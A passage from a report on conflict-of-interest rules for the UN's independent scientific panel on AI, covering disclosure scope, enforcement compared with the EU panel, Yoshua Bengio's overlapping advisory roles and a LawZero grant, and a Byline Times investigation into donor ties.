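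Publishing every interest also has drawbacks. Members are volunteers, and having to disclose all their investments or their relatives' jobs could put good candidates off. Researchers in some countries might face trouble at home if their foreign grants were made public. The panel could give readers most of the information they need by publishing members' employers, company roles, shareholdings above a certain value and major research funders, and showing the rest only to a committee.

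Under the regulation the European Union (2025) adopted for its panel, experts must update their declarations before appointment and whenever their circumstances change. If they don't, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act, can take measures that include dismissal. Resolution 79/325 also makes disclosure a continuing duty, but it sets no penalty for ignoring that duty and contains no procedure for removing a member. Since the General Assembly appointed the members, it could presumably act in a serious case, but a vote of 193 states is impractical for minor lapses such as a late declaration.

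### Indirect ties and overlapping roles

Some possible conflicts come from a member's advisory roles rather than their employer. Kahl looks at Bengio, who has advised several governments and institutions at once. In July 2025 the UK named Bengio to the advisory board of the Alignment Project, which funds AI safety research. The programme later awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project he leads.

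The British government says the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects receive grants, and that the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. Kahl accepts both points but worries that an adviser may help shape a programme's priorities before anyone applies, and that each institution checks only its own decision without considering how an expert's roles affect one another. He describes these as questions for the institutions and does not accuse Bengio of anything.

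Paragraph 2 covers the grant as a professional and financial interest, because LawZero works on the safety risks that the UN panel assesses. Disclosing it would be enough in most cases. The grant might matter more if the panel had to judge whether governments' spending on safety research was producing results. Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel, according to Kahl. That panel requires independence from AI providers, so he has presumably met a stricter test than the UN's on ties to companies.

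Byline Times, a British news outlet, raised a more serious challenge on 25 September 2026, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident. Ahmed reported that the "supposedly independent panel" had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, which named OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the outlet's investigation.

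The allegation concerns funders, so it is less direct than a complaint about a member on a company's payroll. Such a tie could arise if, for example, a foundation supported a member's research institute and had also invested in an AI company. Whether that was a real conflict would depend on how large the grant was, whether the foundation still had a stake in the company and whether it had any say over the research. The direction of any bias would not be obvious either, because the same person can invest in an AI company, which might make them welcome reassuring findings, and fund research on AI risk, which might make them welcome alarming ones.

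The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest because some can be expected to have them, so acknowledging a conflict does not prove misconduct. If the UN knew about the ties before the appointments and took sensible precautions, the system worked, though out of public view, but if it learned of them from a journalist, the disclosure rule failed. Publishing the dates of the declarations and the measures taken would show which happened.

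No member appears to have lost their seat because of the investigation. The United Nations page still listed all 40 members on 21 September, shortly before the article came out, and there has been no public sign of a resignation since. Kahl still described Bengio and Ressa as the elected Co-Chairs on 19 November.
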